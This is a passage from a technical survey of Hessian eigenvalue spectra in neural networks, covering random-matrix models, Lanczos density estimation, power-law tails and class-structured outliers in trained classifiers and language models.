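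The weights $\ell''$ depend on the inputs they multiply, but Liao and Mahoney prove that the limiting density is the same as if the two were independent. The density depends on the ratio of the input dimension $p$ to the number of examples, the eigenvalues of the input covariance, and the distribution of $\ell''$. If $\ell''$ is constant, as it is for a linear neuron with squared loss, and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances, the density is the Marchenko-Pastur law.

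Most of the experiments use $p = 800$ and 6,000 examples. With logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, $\ell''$ never exceeds ¼, so the bulk is bounded. For uncorrelated inputs with unit variance, it ends below about 0.47. The histogram looks like a rescaled Marchenko-Pastur law, although the exact density is a different curve. With the exponential loss $e^{-yh}$, where $y = \pm1$, the bulk has no upper limit as the problem grows. If $h$ has unit variance, the largest of the 6,000 values of $\ell''$ is about 40, and that example alone can produce an eigenvalue near $40\times800/6{,}000\approx5$.

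The input covariance matters as much as the loss. The logistic Hessian has a single bulk when half the input directions have variance 1 and half have variance 2, but the bulk splits in two when the variances are 1 and 4. Liao and Mahoney conclude that the visual fit to the Marchenko-Pastur law is not robust, because changing the loss, how the labels are generated or the input covariance can destroy it. The shape of the input distribution seems to matter less. With 1,200 examples, their formula matched eigenvalue histograms for Gaussian inputs, inputs of ±1 and inputs with moderately heavy tails.

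Liao and Mahoney's phase retrieval example raises a question about free addition, the rule Pennington and Bahri used to combine the Gauss-Newton and residual matrices. In this example, a neuron with output $h^2$ must recover $w_*$ from targets $y = (w_*^\top x)^2$. With the loss $(y-h^2)^2/4$, the weight $\ell''$ is $3h^2-y$, which splits into $2h^2$ from the Gauss-Newton matrix and $h^2-y$ from the residual matrix. Both are weighted sums of the same matrices $x_ix_i^\top$, so their eigenvectors are related and free addition may not apply. Liao and Mahoney don't need it because they calculate the spectrum of the sum directly, and they find a sizeable share of negative eigenvalues.

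Their model produces two kinds of outlier. If the inputs have mean $\mu$ and $w = w_* = 0$, the logistic Hessian is a quarter of a spiked covariance matrix, so Baik and Silverstein's threshold and outlier position apply, with $\beta = \|\mu\|^2$. For 512 dimensions, 2,048 examples and $\|\mu\|^2 = 0.8$, the formula gives an outlier at 0.591, just above the bulk edge at 0.5625.

The other kind of outlier can appear even when the inputs have no structure. With $\mu = 0$ and $\|w\| = 2$, the logistic Hessian has an isolated eigenvalue *below* the bulk, whose eigenvector points partly along $w$. This happens because the logistic loss curves least on examples where $|h|$ is large, and moving along $w$ has the most effect on those examples. With unlimited data, the curvature would be about 0.06 along $w$ and 0.15 in directions perpendicular to $w$. As $\|w\|$ increases, the outlier first separates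 from the bulk and then moves back towards it, while its eigenvector becomes steadily better aligned with $w$. An outlier's distance from the bulk is therefore an unreliable measure of how informative its eigenvector is. For phase retrieval, an outlier of this type can appear above the bulk instead.

An eigenvalue may also look isolated because of the sample size. The phase-retrieval Hessian with $p = 800$ has an apparent outlier at the top, but its bulk is unbounded, so the theory predicts that the outlier will merge into the bulk as the dimension and the number of examples grow.

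### More layers

Extra layers increase the identity term in the tangent kernel. In Fan and Wang's formula for $L$ hidden layers, with the activation scaled to $\eta = 1$, this term is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big(\eta'^{\,j}-\zeta^{\,j}\big).$$

For the error function, the guaranteed gap is 0.31 with one hidden layer and 5.75 with five. The mean eigenvalue also grows, from 2.2 to 10.6, so the gap rises from 14% to 54% of the mean. When widths are proportional to the number of examples, the bulk is narrower relative to the mean in a deep random network than in a shallow one. The limit holds for a fixed depth and does not describe isolated eigenvalues.

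Hayase and Karakida (2020), in *The Spectrum of Fisher Information of Deep Networks Achieving Dynamical Isometry*, replace the Gaussian weights with scaled random orthogonal matrices. Their networks have $L$ weight matrices, all of size $M\times M$, so there are as many outputs as hidden units. They choose the weights and activations to give the network approximate dynamical isometry, meaning that the singular values of the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the inputs are close to 1. Small changes in the input then neither grow nor shrink much as they pass through the layers.

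To make the problem tractable, they compute the Fisher matrix for a single input, which equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for a dataset of one example. It has $LM^2$ eigenvalues, of which at most $M$ are nonzero. Divided by $M$, these are the eigenvalues of a sum with one term per layer:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} q_{\ell-1}\,D_\ell D_\ell^\top,$$

where $q_{\ell-1}$ is the mean squared activity that enters layer $\ell$, and $D_\ell$ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the signals in that layer. In a linear network with orthogonal weights and $q_0 = 1$, every term is the identity, so all $M$ eigenvalues equal $L$. Hayase and Karakida prove that nonlinear networks come close to this. As the depth increases, the nonzero eigenvalues concentrate at the maximum, which grows in proportion to the depth.

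For two hidden layers, they give the whole distribution. In a piecewise linear version of tanh, for example, a share $\alpha$ of the units in each hidden layer can have a nonzero slope while the rest are saturated. If the scales are set so that an unsaturated path through the network preserves the signal, with mean squared activity 1 in every layer, their formula at $\alpha = 0.9$ puts 80% of the nonzero eigenvalues at exactly 3 and 10% at exactly 1, with the last 10% spread between 2 and 2.36.

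Isometry thus keeps the sensitivity to the input independent of depth, but the sensitivity to the parameters still grows with every added layer, so deeper networks of this kind need smaller steps. Hayase and Karakida confirmed in experiments that the appropriate step size at the start of online training, where each update uses fresh data, is inversely proportional to depth. They also found the same concentration of eigenvalues for a small number of inputs.

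## The bulk of the spectrum in trained deep networks

An image classifier with 28 million parameters has a Hessian with about $8\times10^{14}$ entries, which would take up about 3,000 terabytes. Researchers therefore estimate the spectrum instead of storing the matrix and computing all of its eigenvalues. The estimates are least reliable near zero, where nearly all the eigenvalues lie.

### Estimating a spectrum without storing the matrix

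The method requires only products of the Hessian $H$ with a vector. For a fixed vector $v$, $\nabla L(\theta)\cdot v$ is a scalar function of the parameters, and its gradient is $Hv$. Automatic differentiation computes $Hv$ with about as much compute as a few gradient evaluations.

Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, explain how to get from these products to a spectral density. Draw $v$ with independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/P$. If $q_j$ is the unit eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$, then for any function $F$

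$$v^\top F(H)\,v = \sum_j (v\cdot q_j)^2\,F(\lambda_j).$$

Each weight $(v\cdot q_j)^2$ is $1/P$ on average, so the expected value of this sum is the average of $F$ over all the eigenvalues. If $F$ is a narrow bump centred at $t$, the sum estimates the density near $t$.

The Lanczos algorithm approximates the sum. It starts from $v$, scaled to unit length. At each step it multiplies the latest vector by $H$, removes the components along the vectors it already has, and rescales the remainder to unit length. After $m$ steps the vectors form the columns of a matrix $Q$, and $T = Q^\top HQ$ is a small $m\times m$ matrix with nonzero entries only on the diagonal and next to it. Let $\ell_i$ be the eigenvalues of $T$ and $\omega_i$ the squared first entries of its unit eigenvectors. Then

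$$v^\top F(H)\,v \approx \sum_{i=1}^m \omega_i\,F(\ell_i),$$

up to the squared length of $v$, which is very close to 1. The approximation is exact if $F$ is a polynomial of degree at most $2m-1$. So $m$ steps replace millions of eigenvalues with $m$ weighted points that have the same first $2m-1$ moments, as seen by the vector $v$. Replacing each point with a Gaussian bump and averaging over several random vectors gives a smooth curve.

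Ghorbani and colleagues checked this on a network small enough that they could also compute every eigenvalue. It had 20 hidden units and 15,910 parameters, and was trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. They used 90 steps, ten random vectors and bumps of variance $10^{-5}$. The area between the estimated curve and the exact smoothed curve was about 0.0012.

### What the estimate resolves poorly

That accuracy applies to the *smoothed* density. A bump of variance $10^{-5}$ has a standard deviation of about 0.003, so smoothing hides any structure much finer than that, including a small gap above zero.

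Too few Lanczos steps can also create a false gap. If the eigenvalues are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two steps give points at 0.21 and 0.79 with equal weight. Taken literally, these points imply a wide gap that the spectrum doesn't have. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) found a gap between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ in one of his Gauss-Newton spectra and attributed it to too few Lanczos steps, although he used 2,048. Both kinds of error affect the main test of the Marchenko-Pastur law, which is whether there is a gap above zero.

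Outliers make the problem worse because they stretch the range that the points must cover. With Papyan's usual setting of 128 steps, the bumps have a standard deviation of about 0.27% of the full range. If the largest eigenvalue is 10, the standard deviation is about 0.03, and a bulk narrower than this looks like a single spike. Papyan therefore removed the largest eigenvalues first. For some spectra he also estimated the density of the logarithm of the eigenvalues, which spreads out the region near zero.

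The height of an isolated peak is also unreliable. An outlier's weight depends on a single squared Gaussian number, $(v\cdot q_j)^2$, whose standard deviation is 1.4 times its mean. Averaging over ten random vectors reduces the relative error to about 45%. The outlier's position is much more accurate, since Lanczos finds extreme eigenvalues first.

For very large models, some researchers replace automatic differentiation with a finite difference:

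$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

If the step $\varepsilon$ is too small, rounding errors dominate, and if it is too large, the curvature changes over the step. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) varied $\varepsilon$ for Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Outliers appeared between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, but at $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$ the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix, without clear outliers. A spectrum can therefore look random simply because of how it was computed.

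### The first measurements on large networks

Earlier studies had computed exact spectra for networks with a few thousand parameters and found a bulk near zero with a few outliers. In 2018 and 2019, Papyan and, independently, Ghorbani and colleagues used Lanczos methods to look for the same pattern in networks of practical size.

Papyan trained VGG11, which has 28 million parameters, and ResNet18, in which some connections skip layers. Both are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. He trained them on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each combination of network and dataset, he used 20 training-set sizes, from 10 to 5,000 images per class, and chose the learning rate from 100 candidates. The bulk and the outliers appeared in all the datasets, with roughly as many outliers as classes.

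He then separately estimated the spectra of the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ and the residual matrix $R$ (which his paper calls $H$). For VGG11 on MNIST, the outliers came from $G$, but most of the bulk came from $R$. On the training data, the bulk of $G$ was much narrower than that of the full Hessian.

On CIFAR-10, the eigenvalues of $G$ first grew relative to those of $R$ during training and peaked around the time the training error stopped falling quickly. They then shrank, in some runs until they were negligible by comparison. Even an exact formula for the Gauss-Newton matrix would therefore not describe the bulk of these networks' Hessians at the end of training.

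Ghorbani and colleagues studied a ResNet-32 with 460,000 parameters on CIFAR-10. They also studied larger ResNet and VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Large negative eigenvalues dominated the ResNet-32's Hessian before training but disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1% of the training run. From then on, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero.

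Even so, the small eigenvalues matter. In a ResNet-32 trained without batch normalisation (rescaling each unit's signal by its mean and variance over the mini-batch), eigenvalues near zero made up almost half the sum of the absolute eigenvalues. Negative eigenvalues also persisted when the network could not fit its data. At the end of training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the absolute values of the positive and negative eigenvalues had nearly equal sums, 0.449 and 0.434 in the units of the smoothed density.

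The bulk also depended on choices that no random-matrix formula includes. The large eigenvalues shrank towards zero when Ghorbani and colleagues lowered the learning rate partway through training, and also when they removed the skip connections. Batch normalisation moved the outliers closer to the bulk.

### Granziol's comparison on CIFAR-100

Granziol compared the spectra of two trained networks directly with the standard laws. One was a VGG-16 with about 15.3 million parameters, and the other was a PreResNet-110, a much deeper network with skip connections. He trained both with cross-entropy loss for 300 passes through the CIFAR-100 training set, which has 50,000 images in 100 classes.

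At the end of training, both networks' Hessian spectra had a tall peak at zero, an asymmetric bulk and outliers, some of them negative. Neither spectrum was semicircular. Granziol then split the VGG-16's Hessian into its two parts at several points during training.

The Marchenko-Pastur law predicts a wide gap above zero in the spectrum of the Gauss-Newton matrix. Under cross-entropy, each image contributes at most 99 independent rows to the Jacobian, so there are at most 4.95 million nonzero eigenvalues and the ratio $c$ is at least 3.1. At $c = 3.1$, the law puts 68% of the eigenvalues at exactly zero and the rest between 0.19 and 2.46 times their own mean. Granziol instead takes $c$ to be the number of parameters divided by the number of images, about 306, which narrows the predicted range of the nonzero eigenvalues to between 0.89 and 1.12 times their mean.

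The measured spectrum had no gap. Apart from the outliers, nearly all of its mass was close to zero, and the density fell quickly from there. Adjusting the variance $\sigma^2$, the law's only remaining free parameter, cannot fix the mismatch, because a $\sigma^2$ small enough to close the gap also pushes the whole bulk into the spike at zero.

The spectrum of the residual matrix did not fit the predicted semicircle either. On a logarithmic scale, a semicircle looks almost flat and then ends abruptly, whereas the measured spectrum had a sharp peak at zero and fell steeply on both sides. Unlike Papyan, Granziol also found outliers in the residual matrix, though they were smaller than those of the Gauss-Newton matrix.

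### Could the networks be too small for the limit?

The Marchenko-Pastur and semicircle laws are limits for infinitely large matrices. Granziol argues that finite size cannot explain the mismatch, because theorems bound how far a random matrix's spectrum strays from its limit. The error shrinks at least as fast as $P^{-1/4}$, or about 0.02 for ten million parameters if we ignore the constant in front. (For the Marchenko-Pastur law with $c$ very close to 1, the guaranteed rate is only $P^{-5/48}$, which gives about 0.19, but $c$ is well above 1 here.)

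This argument works for the matrices the theorems cover, which have independent entries. If the Hessian of VGG-16 were a Wigner matrix, the histogram of its eigenvalues would be very close to a semicircle.

A deep network's parameter count is a poor guide to how close the network is to the limit in which formulas derived from its structure hold. In Pennington and Worah's model, the error depends on the width, and at width 128 it is still large enough to blur the lower edge of the spectrum.

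Granziol also argues that the mismatch undermines Choromanska and colleagues' conclusion that above a certain loss nearly all critical points are saddles with many descending directions. Their proof relies on the fact that, in the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble, for any fixed $k$, the probability that the $k$-th smallest eigenvalue lies well inside the bulk falls like $e^{-CP^2}$ for some constant $C$. Granziol says that outliers invalidate this bound.

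A bound of the same form still holds when the number of outliers is fixed, because adding a matrix of rank $r$ cannot raise the $k$-th smallest eigenvalue above the original $(k+r)$-th smallest. The wrong shape of the bulk is a more serious problem, because the formula that counts the critical points assumes the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble specifically.

### Products of random matrices and sparse random matrices

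Granziol proposes two replacements, both of which produce a peak at zero.

One model is a product of several independent Gaussian matrices. It is a natural choice for deep networks because their gradients contain products of the layers' weight matrices. Multiplying matrices spreads out their singular values, because a direction that several factors shrink ends up with a singular value near zero. If the factors have different dimensions, the narrowest one limits the rank of the product, which adds eigenvalues at exactly zero.

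For the residual matrix, Granziol fits the density

$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{1}{l\pi\sigma^2}\,|\lambda|^{-2+2/l},\qquad |\lambda|\le\sigma,$$

where $l$ is the number of factors, and reports excellent agreement. However, this formula describes a different kind of spectrum. A product of independent Gaussian matrices is not symmetric, so its eigenvalues are complex, and $\rho$ is a density per unit *area* of the complex plane. With $l = 1$ it is the uniform density on a disc. The eigenvalues of the residual matrix are real. Read as a density along the real line, the formula has infinite area at zero for every $l\ge2$. The fit shows that the measured histogram resembles a steep power of $|\lambda|$, but it does not show that the residual matrix is a product of Gaussian matrices.

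For the Gauss-Newton matrix, he simulates $\tilde X\tilde X^\top$, where $\tilde X$ is a product of five matrices of various dimensions. This is a legitimate symmetric model, and the simulated spectra do look like the measured ones. (The paper prints the density near zero as $\lambda^{-(1+1/s)}$, which also has infinite area there. For a product of $s$ square matrices, the correct power is $\lambda^{-s/(s+1)}$, which gives the familiar $\lambda^{-1/2}$ for $s=1$.)

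The other proposal is a sparse random matrix, made by keeping each entry of a Wigner matrix, or of the factor $X$ in a Wishart matrix $XX^\top$, with probability $k/P$ and setting the rest to zero. About $k$ nonzero entries remain in each row. If $k$ stays fixed as the matrix grows, about $e^{-k}$ of the rows of the Wigner matrix are all zeros (14% for $k = 2$), and each contributes an eigenvalue at exactly zero. A few rows have unusually many nonzero entries and produce eigenvalues beyond the edge of the semicircle.

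Granziol also checked whether the Hessian is sparse by sampling rows for the VGG-16. Only about 8% of the sampled entries were smaller than $10^{-8}$, his threshold for numerical precision, though 84% were smaller than $10^{-6}$. A typical row therefore has around 14 million entries above the precision threshold, while the sparse model assumes only a handful. He concludes that sparsity is relevant but does not by itself determine the spectrum.

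The sparse Wigner matrix has two free settings, the variance and $k$. The product of five matrices has up to seven: the number of factors, five dimensions and the variance. Granziol chose these settings to resemble the measurements and judged the match by eye. He reports no numerical measure of fit and does not test whether settings chosen for one network predict the spectrum of another. His evidence against the simple laws is therefore much stronger than his evidence for these two models.

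### What the mismatch refutes

Granziol's comparison cannot show that training causes a mismatch, because almost everything else changes too. The VGG-16 has 16 layers of trained weights, cross-entropy loss, photographs as inputs and only 100 outputs, so it breaks nearly every assumption of Pennington and Worah's formula. He also compared its Gauss-Newton matrix with the plain Marchenko-Pastur law rather than with Pennington and Worah's density, and that law had already failed for Pennington and Bahri's untrained network.

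Much simpler models also fail to match the standard laws. Logistic regression has no hidden layer and no residual matrix, yet when Baskerville plots its Hessian spectrum on MNIST beside a semicircle, the two look nothing alike.

The cross-entropy loss alone could explain the missing gap. Suppose there are two classes, so each image contributes one row to the Jacobian, and the rows are pure noise with 306 times as many parameters as images. The rows are then nearly perpendicular, so $JJ^\top$ is close to a multiple of the identity. The Gauss-Newton matrix weights each row by $p_n(1-p_n)$, so its nonzero eigenvalues are proportional to these weights to within about 12%.

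An image that the network classifies with probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.09, and one that it classifies with probability 0.999 has a weight of 0.001. A trained classifier is very confident on most of its training images and less confident on a few, so most of the nonzero eigenvalues would lie close to zero, with a tail of larger ones and no clear gap. Granziol observed roughly this spectrum, and here it comes from a Jacobian that is random by construction. The missing gap therefore rules out a model in which all rows have equal variance but is still compatible with a random Jacobian.

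The Marchenko-Pastur law has a more general form that allows unequal variances. If the true covariance has eigenvalues $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_p$ and there are $n$ observations, the rank-one rule for R-transforms gives

$$z = \frac1g + c\cdot\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^p\frac{\tau_j}{1-\tau_jg},\qquad c = \frac pn,$$

where $g$ is the Stieltjes transform of the $n\times n$ version of the matrix, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues. Setting every $\tau_j$ to 1 recovers the ordinary law. When $n$ is much larger than $p$, the spectrum is simply the list of the $\tau_j$, so by choosing them freely we can reproduce any histogram of non-negative eigenvalues.

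A good fit with this general law is therefore meaningless unless the $\tau_j$ are obtained independently of the spectrum being explained. Fan and Wang met this condition for random networks by predicting the kernel's spectrum from the measured covariance of the inputs. For a trained classifier, we could compute the weights $p_n(1-p_n)$ from the network's predictions and test how much of the spectrum they explain without fitting anything to the Hessian. Granziol's paper does not include such a test.

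If the spread of the nonzero eigenvalues came only from sampling noise, as in the ordinary Marchenko-Pastur law, it would depend on the number of examples. Granziol and Juarev increased the data for Pythia-160M 30-fold and saw no meaningful change in the Hessian's spectrum. Sampling noise therefore seems to explain little of the spread in that model, at least in the part of the spectrum their method resolves.

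### Power laws

Several groups have described the bulk with a power law instead. If the $k$-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to $k^{-s}$, the number of eigenvalues above $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/s}$, and the density is proportional to $\lambda^{-(1+1/s)}$.

Papyan had already reported this for the residual matrix of a VGG11, trained on MNIST and evaluated on test images. The spectrum was almost perfectly symmetric about zero, as Pennington and Bahri's argument for ReLU networks requires, but its density fell as a power of $|\lambda|$ instead of following a semicircle. A fit to part of the spectrum gave an exponent of −2.7, and a fit to the same spectrum estimated on a logarithmic scale gave −2.2. Both fits had an $R^2$ of 0.99, so a high $R^2$ does not guarantee an accurate exponent.

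Comparing trained with untrained networks isolates the effect of training better than Granziol's comparison did. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) examined both. According to the summary of its result in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022), well-trained networks have power-law Hessian spectra, while random networks deviate significantly from a power law. In *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (2025), Tang, Gu and colleagues extended the finding to language models and interpreted the power law as a consequence of maximum entropy, without modelling the Hessian's entries as random. They also found that the power-law structure of a language model's Hessian predicts generalisation during training, whereas the usual sharpness measures are nearly useless for this.

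Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurement for a language model in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained a transformer with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text, using batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences. They resolved the spectra of the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix over six orders of magnitude, using a very large number of Lanczos steps and rigorous error bands.

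The spectrum often split into two parts. The last layer, which turns the network's activity into a score for each token, dominated the upper part, whose size depended on the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The lower part was a power-law tail with $s\approx1$. This tail stayed the same at every batch size and when the parameters were rescaled as in the Adam optimiser.

With $s = 1$, small eigenvalues contribute a large share of the total. If the $k$-th of a million eigenvalues is $1/k$, those smaller than a thousandth of the largest account for 48% of the sum. Ghorbani and colleagues found something similar around zero in their ResNet-32.

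The matrix with these eigenvalues also matters for training. Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss with a quadratic function built from the Gauss-Newton matrix and continued training on it. The quadratic predicted the decrease in the true loss to within 10% for at least another 8.4% of the total training tokens when they made the switch 90% of the way through the run, but for at most 0.3% when they made it 10% of the way through.

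The table compares the measured tails with random-matrix models. The measured powers apply only over the range each study resolved, because a density this steep would have infinite area if it continued to zero.

| Spectrum | Density towards small eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Semicircle | constant |
| Marchenko-Pastur, $c\neq1$ | zero, because of the gap |
| Marchenko-Pastur, $c=1$ | $\lambda^{-1/2}$ |
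| Random linear network with one hidden layer | constant |
| Wishart product of $s$ square matrices | $\lambda^{-s/(s+1)}$ |
| Residual matrix of a trained VGG11 (measured) | $\lvert\lambda\rvert^{-2.2}$ or $\lvert\lambda\rvert^{-2.7}$ |
| Trained language model (measured) | about $\lambda^{-2}$ |

None of these models has a tail as steep as the measured tails. Even for a product of many square matrices, the eigenvalue density only approaches $\lambda^{-1}$, which gives equal numbers of eigenvalues between 0.001 and 0.01 and between 0.01 and 0.1. The language model has about ten times as many in the lower range as in the upper. The general Marchenko-Pastur law can match this if the true covariance follows a power law, but it doesn't explain why the covariance would.

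A power law may also be only an approximation over a limited range. Calvo (2026), in *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, measured the curvature of single layers along the singular directions of each layer's gradient. The decay exponent of this curvature matched the product of two other fitted exponents, with a median error of about 2% over 93 layers. However, most of the fits covered only the 20 largest singular values.

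Calvo compared different curves for the singular values themselves and found that a log-normal curve, which bends downwards on a log-log plot, fitted most CIFAR-10 layers better than a power law. In a VGG-16 trained on a larger set of images, the best fit changed from mostly log-normal at the start to a mixture of power laws and exponentials. These results are a reason to compare a power law with alternatives before accepting it, although they concern singular values of gradients rather than eigenvalues of the Hessian.

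For the largest language models, the bulk is still mostly unresolved. *HessFormer* (2025) presents estimates of the leading Hessian eigenvalues of a 70-billion-parameter model, and Granziol and Juarev estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. Their estimate shows large negative eigenvalues, but they used ten Lanczos steps, so each random vector gives at most ten points to represent 120 billion eigenvalues. Meterez and colleagues note that estimates with 10 to 20 steps resolve the tails poorly.

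## The outliers and the class structure of the data

The Hessian of a trained classifier usually has about as many outlier eigenvalues as there are classes, and Papyan found that VGG11's outliers come from the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. To explain the outliers, we therefore need to find a large, low-rank part of $G$ whose rank depends on the number of classes.

### The first counts

*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, 2016) computed exact Hessians of very small networks. In the simplest experiment, ReLU networks with 18 to 434 parameters learned to separate two Gaussian clouds centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). After training, two eigenvalues stood apart from the rest. Increasing the network's size only added eigenvalues near zero. Isolated eigenvalues also appeared with squared loss. When the clouds were wide enough to overlap, the top two eigenvalues grew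 by far more than they varied between random starting points, although the weights had similar norms.

In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) repeated this with $k$ Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. Their networks had two hidden layers of 30 units and $k$ outputs. To count the outliers, they plotted the eigenvalues in order and looked for the bend in the curve.

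| Training of the ReLU network | 2 clusters | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 2 | 5 | 10 | 21 | 49 |
| Mini-batches | 2 | 7 | 15 | 21 | 49 |
| Mini-batches, input covariance ten times larger | 2 | 5 | 9 | 19 | 49 |

The counts are close to the number of clusters, but they depend on the counting rule. If we instead cut the list at its largest gap, the second row becomes 3, 6, 2, 2 and 50. The tanh networks had no clear bend, and the largest gap gave two or three outliers for 2 to 20 clusters.

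The number of outputs also rose with the number of clusters, which confounds the design. Even with no classes in the data, a random network can have outliers that come from activation means, and their number depends on the number of outputs. These counts therefore can't show whether the clusters or the outputs are responsible for the outliers.

Two further experiments used 1,000 MNIST digits. Widening the hidden layer from 10 to 70 units left the upper end of the spectrum almost unchanged. In a convolutional network, training with batches of 512 instead of 10 produced the same number of outliers, but larger ones, so the size of the outliers depends on the training algorithm as well as the data.

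### The spiked covariance model

Sagun and colleagues tried to explain the outliers with a spiked covariance model. They dropped the residual matrix, arguing that it averages to about zero late in training if the prediction errors are uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the outputs. (Papyan later found that the residual matrix is never negligible.) With one output, the remaining matrix is the average of $gg^\top$ over the examples, where $g$ is the output's gradient at one example, scaled by the square root of the loss's curvature.

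Suppose $g = Tx$, where the matrix $T$ is the same for every example and the entries of $x$ are independent with unit variance. Then $G$ is a sample covariance matrix whose true covariance is $TT^\top$. If most eigenvalues of $TT^\top$ equal 1 and a few are larger, the larger ones give outliers at the positions in Baik and Silverstein's formula.

The assumption holds for linear models. But in a network with a hidden layer, the gradient with respect to a first-layer weight contains $\phi'(h)$, which varies with the input, so no fixed $T$ exists. The theorem also takes the true covariance as given, so it predicts where a known spike appears in a finite sample, but not how many spikes a classification problem has.

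Sagun and colleagues computed the Hessian spectrum of a logistic model. When the data formed one Gaussian cloud, they assigned the spectrum to the Marchenko-Pastur case, which Liao and Mahoney showed to be only approximately right. With two clouds and two classes, the spectrum had one large outlier, at 93, 454 and 820 for parameter-to-example ratios of 0.02, 1 and 2, respectively. They did not calculate where the theory predicts this outlier should be.

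### Splitting the Gauss-Newton matrix by class

Papyan (2019), *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, starts from the fact that $G$ is a second-moment matrix. Unlike a covariance matrix, $G$ averages outer products of vectors without first subtracting their mean, so a large shared mean produces a large eigenvalue. The derivation below uses the slightly different weights from Papyan (2020), *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*.

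Take a classifier with cross-entropy loss, $C$ equally common classes and $N$ examples. Example $i$ has Jacobian $J_i$ and predicted probabilities $p_i$. Let $e_{c'}$ be the vector with a one in position $c'$ and zeros elsewhere, and define

$$g_{ic'} = J_i^\top(p_i - e_{c'}).$$

This is the gradient that example $i$ would have if its label were $c'$. Multiplying out the brackets shows that $\sum_{c'}p_{ic'}(p_i-e_{c'})(p_i-e_{c'})^\top = \mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top$, so

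$$G = \frac1N\sum_i\sum_{c'}p_{ic'}\,g_{ic'}g_{ic'}^\top.$$

Every vector in this sum has two class indices, the true class $c$ of the example and the hypothetical label $c'$. Collect the vectors with the same pair $(c,c')$. Their total weight $w_{cc'}$ is $\frac1N\sum_{i\in c}p_{ic'}$, and $g_{cc'}$ is their weighted mean. A second moment is always the outer product of the mean plus the scatter around the mean, and therefore

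$$G = \sum_{c,c'}w_{cc'}\,g_{cc'}g_{cc'}^\top + G_{\text{within}},$$

where $G_{\text{within}}$ contains the differences between examples with the same pair of indices.

Now do the same to the means. For each true class $c$, set aside the pair with $c' = c$ and average the other $C-1$ means. Call the result $g_c$ and its total weight $w_c$. This gives

$$G = \underbrace{\sum_c w_c\,g_cg_c^\top}_{G_{\text{class}}} + \underbrace{\sum_c\sum_{c'\neq c}w_{cc'}(g_{cc'}-g_c)(g_{cc'}-g_c)^\top}_{G_{\text{cross}}} + G_{\text{within}} + \sum_c w_{cc}\,g_{cc}g_{cc}^\top.$$

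The rank of each part limits how many outliers it can produce. $G_{\text{class}}$ has one vector per class, so its rank is at most $C$. In $G_{\text{cross}}$, each class contributes $C-1$ deviations whose weighted sum is zero, so the rank is at most $C(C-2)$. For ten classes these limits are 10 and 80.

Papyan neglects the last term because average gradients are close to zero at the end of training. Its exact size follows from the identity $\sum_{c'}p_{ic'}g_{ic'} = J_i^\top(p_i-p_i) = 0$, which holds for every example. Summing over a class gives $w_{cc}\,g_{cc} = -w_c\,g_c$, so the last term points in the same directions as $G_{\text{class}}$ and is smaller by the factor $w_c/w_{cc}$. If the network gives the true class an average probability of 0.99, this factor is about 1%. The same relation implies that all the means together have rank at most $C(C-1)$.

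The formula for $G_{\text{class}}$ explains why overlapping clusters have larger outliers. The weight $w_c$ is proportional to the average probability that the network assigns to wrong classes, which is higher when the network can't separate the clusters.

### Which part produces which eigenvalues

Papyan tested the decomposition by subtracting one part at a time from the $G$ of a trained VGG11. The training set had 136 CIFAR-10 images per class, so at most 12,240 of the 28 million eigenvalues were nonzero. The nonzero eigenvalues formed three separate groups on a logarithmic scale.

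| Part subtracted from $G$ | What disappeared |
|---|---|
| $G_{\text{class}}$ | the ten outliers at the top |
| $G_{\text{cross}}$ | a small group at the bottom |
| $G_{\text{within}}$ | the main bulk in the middle |
| the term with $c'=c$ | nothing visible |

Subtracting any matrix made from the top ten eigenvectors would also remove ten outliers. The test is informative because Papyan computed $G_{\text{class}}$ by averaging gradients over known classes, without using the eigenvectors.

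The position of the small group varies between networks. In Papyan's general picture of a deep network's spectrum, a "mini-bulk" of roughly $C^2$ eigenvalues lies between the main bulk and the top outliers. In this VGG11, the group from $G_{\text{cross}}$ lay below the main bulk, so its eigenvalues were not outliers. Longer training moved the two groups apart, and more training data brought them together. In the last layer of an eight-layer network trained on MNIST, the mini-bulk did lie above the main bulk.

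The class means also give the approximate size of the top outliers. Papyan computed the eigenvalues of a $C\times C$ matrix of inner products between the class means for three convolutional architectures and most of the datasets from his 2018 study. This takes far less computation than finding eigenvalues of $G$. The estimates fell slightly below the true outliers, as they must, because the omitted parts of $G$ have no negative eigenvalues. Papyan connects the difference with how noise displaces an outlier in a spiked model, but he doesn't calculate the displacement.

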